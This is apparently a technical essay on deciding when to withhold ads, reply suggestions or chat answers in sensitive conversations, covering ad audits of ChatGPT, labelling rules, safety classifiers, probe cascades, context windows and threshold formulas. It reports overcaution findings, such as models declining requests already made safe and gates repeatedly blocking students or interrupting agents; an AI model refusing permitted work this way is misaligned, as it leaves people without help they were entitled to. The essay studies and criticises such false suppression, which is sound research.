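Several groups have counted ads in ChatGPT, but none of the published counts tests whether OpenAI keeps them out of sensitive conversations.

*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), a study from SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, found ads on 12,974 of 50,006 US commercial prompts across 20 subject areas, or 25.94%. The rate in healthcare was 28.69%, slightly above average. This looks like the most damaging figure because it suggests that healthcare was not kept free of ads.

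Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* explains why the healthcare figure doesn't show that the rule was broken. SE Ranking chose commercial prompts and sorted them by industry, but didn't publish them. A request to compare electric toothbrushes might count as healthcare, but the rule is there to protect someone who has just received a diagnosis. The 28.76% rate for news and politics has a similar weakness, since many of those prompts were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions. The healthcare figure does show that health as a broad subject no longer keeps ads away, despite the promise still in the February announcement.

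In the same data, about 14% of the ads were no closer in subject to their own prompt than to a randomly chosen one, and in news and politics the share was 54.2%. If ads appear in unrelated conversations that often, a provider can't rely on ad matching to keep a badly chosen ad away from a grieving user just because the ad has nothing to do with grief.

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa studied who sees ads on ChatGPT with a sock puppet audit, creating 91 simulated accounts to represent users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Three of the researchers wrote about the ads for a policy audience in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, which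 Brookings published in October (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

Their main finding was that accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. Each additional $1,000 in median household income was associated with 2% lower odds of seeing an ad, which compounds to about 18% lower odds over a $10,000 difference and more than 60% over $50,000. The researchers found no significant link with race, though they warn that the sample was too small to settle the matter. They could not tell why income mattered, and the result does not show that OpenAI targets poorer people.

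The income result matters indirectly for judging the conversation rule. If poorer users see more ads in general, they will probably also see more of the ads that should have been withheld, even if the gate misses the same share of sensitive conversations for rich and poor users.

The counts also differ widely. Lurie and her colleagues collected about 2.8 ads for every 100 conversations. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reviewed more than 400,000 responses for the marketing company Evertune and found ads in about 13%, with a low of 6.7% for prompts about games. SE Ranking's rate was twice Evertune's. The prompts, dates and accounts all differed, so no single number describes how often ChatGPT shows ads.

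Most conversations have no ads anyway, so seeing none in a handful of sensitive ones is weak evidence that OpenAI is keeping its promise. If ads normally appear on 26% of similar prompts, ten sensitive prompts would all come back without ads about 5% of the time even if OpenAI had no rule. If the rate is 2.8 ads per 100 conversations, a tester would need roughly 100 sensitive conversations without an ad to reach the same level of confidence.

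### Asking people what they would rather see

A written rule still needs a set of conversations that people have labelled "show" or "withhold". Teams usually ask labellers whether a conversation is sensitive, but each labeller may define "sensitive" differently, and the question doesn't address whether the user would be better off with no output, which is what the decision to withhold should depend on.

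It is better to ask people directly whether they would rather see no suggestion at all. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues did this in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2024), as part of a study of what people expect from systems that generate text. They varied features of the input that can hint at someone's identity, including names, roles, locations, dialect and style, and asked people how the system should respond.

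Respondents disagreed for reasons that better instructions would not remove. Some wanted suggestions to adapt to the person because social norms and cultures differ. Others thought adaptation was unnecessary, too hard for a system to do properly, or likely to rest on false assumptions about people. The study concerned identity, not grief or illness, so it doesn't show what a provider should do after a death in the family. It does provide a better question to ask, though people may not agree on the answer.

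Robertson and colleagues' experiments never offered workers an email without suggestions. To fill that gap, a labeller would see the conversation with the exact output the product was about to show, and would choose between that output and nothing. The labeller needs to see the output because people may reject "No problem!" after a death but still accept "I'm so sorry".

The provider should record how people's judgments split, as well as the majority verdict. Suppose ten people look at a message about a bereavement, and six would rather see nothing while four would welcome a suggested condolence. A majority vote labels the conversation unsafe, just as if all ten had agreed. Recording that 60% preferred no output preserves the difference, which helps when someone has to set a threshold. Low agreement is common on such subjects, as Sun and colleagues found with health risks.

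Users can't supply every label, however. Their preferences are good evidence about sensitive subjects but weaker evidence about vulnerable users, since someone with a gambling problem may want to see a casino ad. People planning harm will prefer to get an answer, so labeling harmful intent requires specialists who apply written definitions, like the rules Anthropic wrote for its biology classifier. If a provider doesn't want to speak on certain subjects, its managers have to specify them.

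### A rule for health conversations, worked through

A company that shows ads below a chat assistant's answers and wants to keep them out of health conversations could reasonably start with an existing definition. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, sorts conversations by topic. Its physical health category includes symptoms, illness, medication, treatment, nutrition and exercise, but not purely cosmetic questions. The subject must be a substantial part of the conversation. Only the user's messages count, so a chat about gardening does not become a health conversation if the assistant says "ask your doctor".

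The company's first draft follows that definition closely:

*Show no ad if a substantial part of what the user writes concerns symptoms, illness, medication, treatment, nutrition or exercise.*

Two labellers then apply the draft to six invented conversations.

| What the user writes | First labeller | Second labeller | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants running shoes for flat feet | Withhold | Show | Show |
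| Says her mother has just learned she has breast cancer, and asks what stage 2 means | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Has a biology exam tomorrow and asks how insulin works | Withhold | Withhold | Show |
| Plans a birthday dinner for eight, including one guest with celiac disease | Show | Show | Show |
| Wants a quiet weekend trip with his wife, who had a miscarriage last month | Withhold | Show | Withhold |
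| Says a colleague has found a lump, and asks how long people wait for a scan | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

The labellers agree on four of the six conversations. The first withholds ads in five and the second in three. Two people withholding ads at random at those rates would agree on three of the six on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that allows for chance, is therefore (4 − 3) / (6 − 3), or 0.33, a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Six conversations are far too few to estimate agreement reliably, but they are enough to find faults in the wording.

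The labellers disagree about the running shoes because the draft mentions exercise, but the user is really shopping. The weekend trip is a more serious problem. Most of the message is about travel, so the second labeller followed the draft correctly, and the result is a cheerful hotel ad for a couple who have just lost a pregnancy. This happens because the draft classifies messages by subject, while the company's real concern is the person.

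Both labellers read the draft correctly and withhold the ad from the exam question, yet an ad for a study app would bother nobody. If the company had checked only whether its labellers agreed, it would have counted this as a success. To catch this fault, it has to ask people whether they would rather see no ad.

The company rewrites the rule:

*Show no ad if the user discloses that they, or someone they know, has, may have or is recovering from a serious or private health condition. The disclosure counts wherever it comes in the conversation, even if the latest question is about something else. Schoolwork, a guest's dietary needs and ordinary sports purchases do not count.*

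The new rule gives a clear answer for all six conversations. It allows output in the ones about the shoes and the exam, and withholds it in the ones about the couple planning a trip and the colleague with the lump. OpenAI's entry on health conditions mentions only the user, relatives and close friends, so under that policy, withholding output in the colleague's case would depend on the broader entry about a real person's vulnerability.

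New conversations will expose new gaps in the rule. Suppose a user writes that his doctor told him to watch his blood pressure, and asks which home monitor to buy. One labeller will call that a private health condition, and another will call it shopping and think an ad for a monitor would be useful. The phrase "serious or private" doesn't determine which label is right, and a longer definition probably wouldn't either. The company has to choose, perhaps after asking a few dozen people with high blood pressure what they would prefer, and then add the conversation and its decision to the rule as an example.

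## Building the detector that reads the conversation

A company that has written its rule and labeled some conversations still needs software to apply the rule to the rest. The cheapest option is a list of words, and the most expensive is a large language model that reads the whole chat. Each method tends to make its own kind of mistake, and how far back the detector reads can matter as much as the method.

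### Word lists

A word list flags any message that contains a listed term. It needs no training data and runs almost instantly, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. But it flags some harmless messages and misses some harmful ones, because a phrase can mean something quite different from the words in it.

*Improving Query Safety at Pinterest* (Mahabal, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of search suggestions that a list of blocked words would misjudge on the image-sharing site. "Nude" looks unsafe by itself, but "nude lipstick" is a shopping query. "Wake and bake" contains only innocent words but is about marijuana. Adding more terms to the list doesn't solve the problem. Marijuana has dozens of names, including "pot" and "grass", and blocking them all would also remove suggestions about pressure cookers and lawns.

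A keyword list for grief would have the same problem. The word "died" would flag a message about a phone battery but miss "we lost Dad on Tuesday". If the developer added "lost", the list would also flag messages about missing keys and football results.

### A small classifier trained on users' behavior

A small classifier learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each word. Gmail's triggering model, which Kannan and colleagues at Google described in 2016, shows how such a classifier works and how the choice of labels can undermine it.

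The model uses the text of an incoming email and social signals. The text features are single words and pairs of neighboring words from the body, subject and headers. The social signals include whether the sender is in the recipient's address book or social network and whether the recipient has answered this sender before.

The model turns each word or pair of words into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. Its vocabulary has about a million words, and rarer words share embeddings. It adds up the embeddings for words and pairs separately, which discards nearly all information about word order, and joins the totals to the social signals. Three layers of artificial neurons then turn these inputs into a probability. If the probability passes a threshold, Gmail runs the slower model that chooses replies. The triggering model has only milliseconds for each email because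 it handles hundreds of millions a day.

The labels for Smart Reply's detector came from users' behavior, so nobody had to read the emails. An email was a positive example if its recipient had replied from a mobile device, and a negative example otherwise. The team discarded many of the negative examples to balance the two classes. The full training set for Smart Reply contained 238 million messages, 153 million of which had received no reply.

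The team trained the triggering model on the earlier 80% of the emails and tested it on the later 20%. It achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.854. This means that, given a random email that got a reply and a random one that didn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the product made at the score threshold it used, which gave suggestions to about 11% of messages.

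None of this measures safety. Kannan and colleagues wrote that the triggering component should screen out sensitive topics as well as newsletters, but the labels recorded only whether someone replied. When a close friend writes that her mother has died, most people reply, so the model could easily have given that email a high score. Showing slightly too many suggestions, as the team preferred, also makes sense only if unused ones do no harm, which isn't true after a death.

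Clicks and replies are poor labels for this detector, even though they are free, because they measure engagement rather than whether a conversation is sensitive. Pinterest found a way to label sensitive searches with little manual work. Its engineers began with 20 searches about drugs and looked at search sessions, each containing 5 to 20 queries that one user made within a short time. A query that often appears in sessions with other drug searches is probably about drugs too, whatever words it contains. This method expanded the 20 queries to 15,670, more than 99% of them correct, and also produced about 1.7 million queries unrelated to drugs. The engineers left out queries with middling scores, such as "high on life".

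Mahabal and colleagues used the two sets to train a small text classifier, which still misjudged a few of its own training examples. One was "durban poison", an obscure name for a strain of marijuana. A lookup table of such exceptions can correct these errors when the same query appears again. They report that their method reduced unsafe suggestions on Pinterest by 90%. The lookup table would be harder to use for conversations, because people often repeat a search word for word but rarely repeat a whole chat.

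### Classifiers trained on dialogue

A larger classifier can learn from examples of conversation what people consider unacceptable to say. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) compared one with a word list and Perspective API, the toxicity checker that did poorly on DiaSafety. The classifier had 128 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Its developers trained it first on Reddit posts and then on collections of safe and unsafe remarks.

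The test used 500 remarks by people and chatbots, taken from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The published percentages imply that 217 were unsafe and 283 were safe. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged remarks that were unsafe.

| Tool | Unsafe remarks flagged | Safe remarks flagged | Precision | Coverage (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
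| Word list | 15 of 217 | 1 of 283 | 93.8% | 6.9% |
| Perspective API | 75 of 217 | 16 of 283 | 82.4% | 34.6% |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 107 of 217 | 45 of 283 | 70.4% | 49.3% |

The word list was almost always right when it flagged a remark, but it missed 93% of the unsafe ones. Its accuracy was 59.4%, barely better than the 56.6% a tool would get by flagging nothing. The dialogue classifier found seven times as many unsafe remarks but also flagged 45 safe ones. All three tools would have much lower precision in ordinary traffic, where far fewer than 43% of remarks are unsafe.

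In a separate test with friendly small talk, the dialogue classifier raised a false alarm when a chatbot said, "I'm not much of a wine drinker. I'm more of a whiskey guy." Dinan and colleagues suggest this happened because its training data was labelled by whether a remark is acceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger met online. Talking about alcohol to someone who may be under age arguably isn't. If so, the classifier applied its training standard correctly, but the standard was wrong for a product whose users are adults. A developer who adopts a ready-made classifier should therefore find out what its labellers were asked.

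The comparison used single remarks, so it doesn't show how well any of the tools would filter a whole conversation. The same group also used a larger classifier, with 311 million parameters, that judges a reply in the context of the messages before it.

### Language models that follow written rules

A language model can apply a rule without special training. The developer puts the rule in a prompt, adds the conversation and asks for a verdict. This kind of detector is quick to build, and changing it can be as easy as editing a sentence.

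In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. With a fixed detection prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests. But it also flagged 14.1% of harmless questions about security, such as how a famous data breach happened, and missed 8.6% of short attack requests. Eight other prompts brought no significant improvement.

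A prompted model typically raises false alarms on harmless conversations close to the forbidden subject. A gate on grief, for example, could flag a chat about a sad novel or a question about probate law. Running the monitor on every conversation could also double the cost of the service if the monitor is as capable as the model it monitors.

A company can avoid much of that cost by training a smaller model on examples written to fit the rules. Anthropic described the main steps in August 2026, when it narrowed the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5. It first rewrote the rules for what is in and out of scope, which it calls the classifier's constitution, and described harmless uses in detail. It then asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Next, it created new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Finally, it verified that the new version still flagged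 harmful and dual-use research but let through more harmless requests.

The company from the previous section, which doesn't want ads beside disclosures of illness, could follow the same steps. Its rule already contains the exceptions for schoolwork and sports purchases. A nurse might point out that people often disclose an illness indirectly, for example by asking whether a wig looks natural. The company would add that case to the rule and then have a language model write thousands of conversations, including some that the rule covers and some that it doesn't.

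Some disagreement will remain even with expert advice. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two expert raters applied written rules for mental-health chatbots to the same 94 items. They agreed on 81 when sorting the items into seven categories and on 80 when applying the rule about crisis resources. Despite the similar raw agreement, Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 for the categories and 0.59 for crisis resources. A classifier trained on one expert's answers would also learn that expert's judgments on the disputed items.

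If every unsafe training conversation contains an obvious phrase, the classifier learns to match that phrase rather than assess the whole conversation. *UniGuard* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that generates conversations to train safety classifiers. Under these instructions, the user should usually not announce a bad intention, each message should add to the risk or the ambiguity, and the correct label in difficult examples should depend on several messages. *UniGuard* labels the assistant's behavior, but data for a gate needs the same qualities. For the ad company, one conversation might begin with the user mentioning a miscarriage and end with a question about hotels. A harmless counterpart would begin with the user mentioning a new job and end with exactly the same question, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart from the last message.

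The final check should include conversations written by people. For *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik generated conversations of eight user messages that gradually become harmful, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Two small ready-made classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of about 1. On 972 conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, but Llama Guard fell to 0.695. A compact model that the researchers trained only on generated conversations scored 0.919.

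Even the second test may have been too easy. All its harmful conversations came from one collection and all its harmless ones from another, so a classifier could have done well partly by recognizing the collection. The researchers found a more blatant flaw in CoSafe, an existing test set. Its harmful conversations all had three user messages and its harmless ones all had one, so a program that only counted messages would have gotten a perfect score of 1.

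### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on every conversation and sends only the doubtful ones to a more expensive check. If the cheap check costs *a* per conversation, the expensive one costs *b*, and the cheap one passes on a share *p*, the average cost is:

cost = *a* + *p* × *b*

In one of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With *b* set to 1, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43, which is 57% less compute than running the second classifier on all traffic. The first classifier accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute. The whole system cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single large classifier before it, but a more efficient second classifier would have cut it by a factor of 3 even without a cascade.

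The first check uses most of the compute, so passing on less traffic would save little. Even if it passed on nothing, the total compute would still be 0.33. A first check that needs almost no compute saves much more, which is why Anthropic's final version begins with a probe that reuses numbers the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. With *a* close to zero and *p* at 5.5%, the total compute falls to about 0.055.

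In a cascade, a check that takes little compute flags conversations for a second check that takes more. The first check can flag many harmless conversations because only the second withholds output. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe, and the first check flags 19 of those and 98 harmless ones. If it withheld output by itself, it would wrongly cut off 98 conversations. If the second check instead withholds output in 17 of the 19 unsafe conversations and 5 of the 98 harmless ones, the cascade covers 85% of the unsafe conversations with 5 false suppressions. The second check can't catch the unsafe conversation that the first one missed, so the first threshold should be low.

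A broad topic filter works well as a first stage for the same reason. OpenAI's safeguards for biology begin with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. Blocking everything it flags would block every biology student, but the classifier only selects content for closer review.

Kramár and colleagues used a cascade with two thresholds, which relies on a probe when its score is very low or very high and runs a language model only when the score falls in between. They found settings that made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. These probes read only the input, so they are gates in the strict sense, whereas Anthropic's classifiers also read the response.

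A cascade works best when its two checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores from their probe and a separate classifier were less similar than the scores from two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores with nearly equal weights also stopped more harmful answers than combining two separate classifiers, even though the two classifiers took more compute to run.

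### Training the generator to offer nothing

Another approach uses no separate detector once the product is running. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained a search-completion model to produce a "reject" token (*Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation*, 2025). The model runs at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and proposes up to four completions as a user types. When the user has typed certain text, such as a sexual swear word, it should propose none.

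During training, a second and much larger model scores each proposed completion for quality and ranks the list. The system inserts the reject token at the point where scores fall below 0.6. It then adjusts the generator so that good completions become more probable than the reject token, and the reject token more probable than bad ones. For a good completion *g*, a bad one *b* and the reject token *r*, training tries to minimize:

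−log σ(log P(*g*) − log P(*r*)) − log σ(log P(*r*) − log P(*b*))

P is the probability the generator assigns, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The total is small when *g* is much more probable than *r*, and *r* is much more probable than *b*.

When the model is in use, the product discards everything ranked below the reject token. If the token comes first, the user sees no completions. The same mechanism can therefore remove every candidate when a beginning has no acceptable completion, or remove one bad candidate from an ordinary list. It takes 20 milliseconds, within the platform's limit of 30, partly because no second model has to check the results.

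This training reduced the share of test cases with at least one "toxic" completion from 19.3% to 6.6%, after an adjustment that penalizes the model for offering fewer completions. The query the user wanted was among the suggestions slightly less often, 29.4% of the time instead of 31.7%. When the user's own text was already toxic, the share of cases with a toxic completion fell from 50.5% to 18.0%, but the wanted query appeared in only 4.2% of cases instead of 13.6%. Wang and colleagues count misspelled completions as toxic, as well as sexual and political ones, so the gain in safety alone is unclear.

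This method suits products that rank several short candidates, such as email reply suggestions. A chat assistant usually writes one long answer, and a reject token at the start would amount to a very brief refusal. The rule also becomes part of the generator, so a company that changes its mind about a subject has to retrain the model that writes the output, whereas Anthropic could retrain its biology classifier separately.

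### How much of the conversation to read

Google's Smart Reply reads no more than ten messages, so a death mentioned eleven messages ago has no effect on its suggestions. In a busy group chat, eleven messages can go by in a couple of minutes. If a detector read only the latest message, the husband in the previous section who wants a quiet weekend with his wife would get a hotel ad if he mentioned the miscarriage in one message and asked about hotels in the next.

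*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) uses a single number, *W*, to set how much of the conversation the detector reads at once. Each time the user writes, the detector scores the latest *W* user messages together, and the conversation's score is the highest that any window has received. If *W* is 1, the detector scores each message alone. A larger *W* provides more context but mixes more harmless text into the passage being scored.

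Some researchers divide conversations into blocks of a fixed size for practical reasons. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) divided messages from the online game platform into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines. Each block was long enough to follow an exchange but short enough for people and language models to read carefully, since models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. However, a conversation that turns bad across the boundary between two blocks may look harmless in both.

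#### What a short window misses

A detector that reads one message at a time fails when the danger lies in the sequence of messages. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik define this case as one where the conversation as a whole is unsafe, each exchange scores below the threshold by itself, and a detector that takes the history into account would still score the conversation above its own threshold.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two classifiers that need little computing power on 500 generated conversations, each of which moved over five messages from an academic question to a plainly harmful request. One classifier flagged every conversation, usually by the second message. The other, which depended more on particular words, caught 96% of them only at the fifth message, when the harmful request appeared in full. The first result probably overstates the classifier's accuracy,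 because all 500 conversations followed the same template, whose wording it could recognize. The test also couldn't reveal false alarms, since every conversation was harmful.

More advanced classifiers can also react late. *PsychoPass* (2026) shortened conversations to six turns, then removed turns from the end to test how early a detector could recognize a harmful conversation. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier, caught 24% of the harmful conversations when it read all six turns, 16% with five and 9% with four. A simple statistical model based on geometric measures of the conversation caught 72% with six turns and 60% with four. But only about 32% of the conversations it flagged were harmful, so it would be a poor choice as the only filter and is more plausible as the first stage of a cascade.

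People who deliberately try to evade detection can reduce the coverage of any of these methods.

#### What a long window gets wrong

A detector that reads the whole conversation has to combine many small judgments into one. Kramár and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on very long prompts and on generated conversations about computer security. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Some of the conversations became malicious over several messages, while others only looked as if they might become malicious.

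| How the detector combines its judgments | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

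When a probe averages its scores over the whole text, one harmful request among thousands of harmless lines barely changes the result. A probe that uses only the highest scores finds the request, but in a longer text there are more chances for a stray word to trigger a false alarm. Averaging the scores over short stretches and then taking the highest average largely solved the problem for long prompts. The three probes also differ in other ways, so the rule for combining scores may not explain all of the difference in their results.

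The conversations remained difficult for every method. The ten-token probe missed about a quarter of the harmful ones, probably because a few neighboring words can't show where a conversation is heading. The language model missed half as many but flagged almost one in five harmless conversations.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that a detector can use the full history. Its system reads each new user message together with all the earlier turns. A small classifier looks for signs that the user may harm themselves or someone else. If it finds any, a second model reasons about whether the risk is real or the user was exaggerating, speaking figuratively or describing something long past. If the second model confirms a risk, the system tells the chatbot how to respond and does not withhold the answer.

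The researchers generated 662 conversations, with 9,348 turns in all, between chatbots and a simulated patient based on real accounts of mental illness. Five psychologists then marked where risk appeared. The detector caught 92% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. It did about as well on conversations of 19 turns or more as on those of 10 or fewer. Its first flag was 1.9 turns away from the psychologists' choice on average, but on the same turn in at least half the conversations. When the psychologists disagreed with each other, they were about two turns apart, so whether a flag came too late is partly a matter of opinion.

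Most of these conversations were unsafe and all were simulated, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary chats. A 15% false alarm rate may be acceptable when the consequence is a more careful answer, but it would be much too high for a gate that could withhold answers from any user.

#### When an old remark keeps firing the gate

A detector that reads the full history also has to discount content that no longer matters. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5, like those on Opus 5, cover everything the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that a user who switches back to Fable 5 after a block may trigger another one, because the original request is still part of the conversation. A student who asked one question about toxins may therefore be blocked again when she asks for help with a cover letter. Editing the earlier message often helps.

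In principle, a detector that understood the conversation would detect that the subject had changed, but current models do this only some of the time. In the paired conversations of *DailySafe*, models did not go ahead with the request in 15% to 29% of trials where an earlier message had made it safe. *DailySafe* tested the models' own replies rather than a separate gate, but a gate built on a similar model could be overcautious in the same way.

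Designers must also decide whether a detector should read a user's earlier chats. If it reads everything the user has ever written, one remark about suicide could affect every later conversation, but if it reads only the current chat, it will miss a danger that becomes clear only when two chats are read together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise called safety summaries. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For now, they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

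OpenAI reports that its update improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, and it designed the tests around difficult cases, so the improvement in everyday use could be much smaller. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note can affect several later conversations, and the user may never learn why the answers changed.

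A product that only withholds ads or suggested replies could use a simpler version. When the gate triggers, the product stores the reason and an expiry date and deletes the exact words. A disclosed miscarriage might block ads for several months, and a death mentioned in a group chat might stop reply suggestions there for a day or two. A block triggered by one ambiguous message could expire as soon as the subject changes. No published study establishes the right periods, so the company would have to ask the people affected, as it did for the rule itself.

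## Setting the threshold between missed unsafe conversations and false suppression

Someone has to decide how high a conversation's risk score must be before the product withholds output. A low threshold catches more unsafe conversations and also cuts off more harmless ones. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which we can't learn from testing the detector.

### A formula for the threshold

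Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is unsafe, and define three costs:

- *L* is the harm of showing output in an unsafe conversation.
- *S* is the harm of silence in an unsafe conversation.
- *B* is the value lost by silence in a safe conversation.

Showing output costs *L* if the conversation is unsafe and nothing if it is safe, so the expected cost is *pL*. Withholding output costs *S* if the conversation is unsafe and *B* if it is safe, so the expected cost is *pS* + (1 − *p*)*B*. The product should withhold output when showing it would cost more:

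*p*(*L* − *S*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L* − *S*)

This works only if *L* is greater than *S*. If withholding the output would do at least as much harm as showing it, no threshold justifies withholding it, however certain the detector is.

Only the ratios between these quantities matter, so *B* can be set to 1. For an email product, a team could estimate *L* by asking how many useful suggestions people would give up to avoid one suggested reply of "No problem!" to an email about a death. If the answer is 50, and silence harms nobody, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

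A chat assistant is different because silence can hurt someone in trouble. The invented values below show how much this matters.

| Case | *B* | *L* | *S* | Withhold output when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply suggestion under a possible bereavement | 1 | 50 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Chat answer to someone who may be in crisis, with a blank screen as the alternative | 1 | 50 | 40 | 9.1% |
| The same chat, with a useful fallback | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 1.2% |
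| The same chat, if a blank screen is worse than a bad answer | 1 | 50 | 60 | Never |

A useful fallback reduces both *S* and *B*, so the product can reasonably withhold the usual output much more often. A team should therefore choose the fallback before it sets the threshold.

The threshold also depends on whose costs the formula includes. Suppose an ad earns a company 2 cents, and the company expects an ad beside a cancer diagnosis to cost it $1 in complaints and bad publicity. Its threshold is 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. If the company also counted the distress to the user and put the total harm at $10, the threshold would be about 0.2%.

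The formula can also account for disagreement among labellers. If six people in ten would rather see no suggestion under a message, *p* is 60% for a user picked at random. If one in ten would object, a majority vote would label the message safe, but 10% is still well above the 2% threshold for email. A majority vote in effect sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only when a bad suggestion and a missing one do equal harm.

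### Turning a score into a probability

The formula takes a probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. Unsafe conversations are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers commonly train on roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. The resulting scores would be correct probabilities if half of all conversations were unsafe.

Suppose 0.5% of conversations are unsafe, or odds of 1 to 199. A score of 0.8 from a classifier trained on balanced data means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the two odds gives 4 to 199, a probability of about 2%. Since the formula gives 2% as the threshold, the email product should withhold suggestions when the score passes 0.8. A developer who set the score threshold itself to 0.02 would withhold suggestions when the real risk was as low as about 1 in 10,000.

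This correction assumes that the training examples otherwise resemble real conversations, which they may not. The team can check by having people label real conversations that scored close to the threshold. If the correction is right, about 20 in every 1,000 of them will be unsafe.

### What a low base rate does

When unsafe conversations are rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones produces many mistakes. Suppose a product handles a million conversations, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are unsafe. A broad gate catches 95% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly fires in 2% of the harmless ones. A narrow gate catches 85% and wrongly fires in 0.1%.

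| | Broad gate | Narrow gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations caught | 4,750 | 4,250 |
| Unsafe conversations missed | 250 | 750 |
| Harmless conversations wrongly silenced | 19,900 | 995 |
| Share of firings that were correct | 19% | 81% |

The broad gate catches 500 more unsafe conversations than the narrow gate, but it also produces 18,905 more false suppressions, or about 38 for each extra unsafe conversation caught. The broad gate is better if *L* − *S* is more than about 38 times *B*. It is therefore better in the email example, where *L* − *S* is 50 times *B*, while the narrow gate is better in the chat example with a blank screen, where *L* − *S* is only 10 times *B*.

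Comparing only the conversations on which the gates differ gives the same answer. If the broad gate fires wherever the narrow one does, it also fires in another 19,405 conversations, of which 500 (2.6%) are unsafe. That share is just above the email threshold of 2% and well below the chat threshold of 9.1%. A team considering whether to loosen or tighten a gate should examine the conversations whose outcome would change, because the gate's overall accuracy gives little information about them.

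A gate that suits one product can fail in another just because unsafe conversations are rarer there. If only 0.05% of conversations were unsafe, the broad gate would catch 50 more unsafe conversations than the narrow one and wrongly suppress output in about 19,000 more harmless ones. That is about 380 false suppressions for each extra catch, too many even for the email product.

### Many checks in one session

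A chat product may run its gate on every message, which gives the gate many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly fires on 0.2% of messages, and a session contains 25 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Over 200 checks, the chance rises to about 33%. This matters for AI agents, which can make hundreds of requests during a single task. Heloir Yan's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes this point about Anthropic's report that its safeguards fire in under 5% of sessions. That rate is tolerable for someone asking questions in a chat box, but it is more of a problem for a job that runs unattended for eight hours. An interruption may also do more harm there, because the agent can waste hours of work or leave a task half finished.

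Checks within a session are rarely independent. A session about toxicology stays on that topic, and the gate may process the same earlier message at every check. False alarms are then concentrated in fewer sessions, each flagged repeatedly. In the extreme case, the same 0.2% error rate would affect only 0.2% of sessions, but every check in them would raise a false alarm. A team therefore needs to count errors by message, by session and by user, since one of these rates can be low while another is high.

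### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

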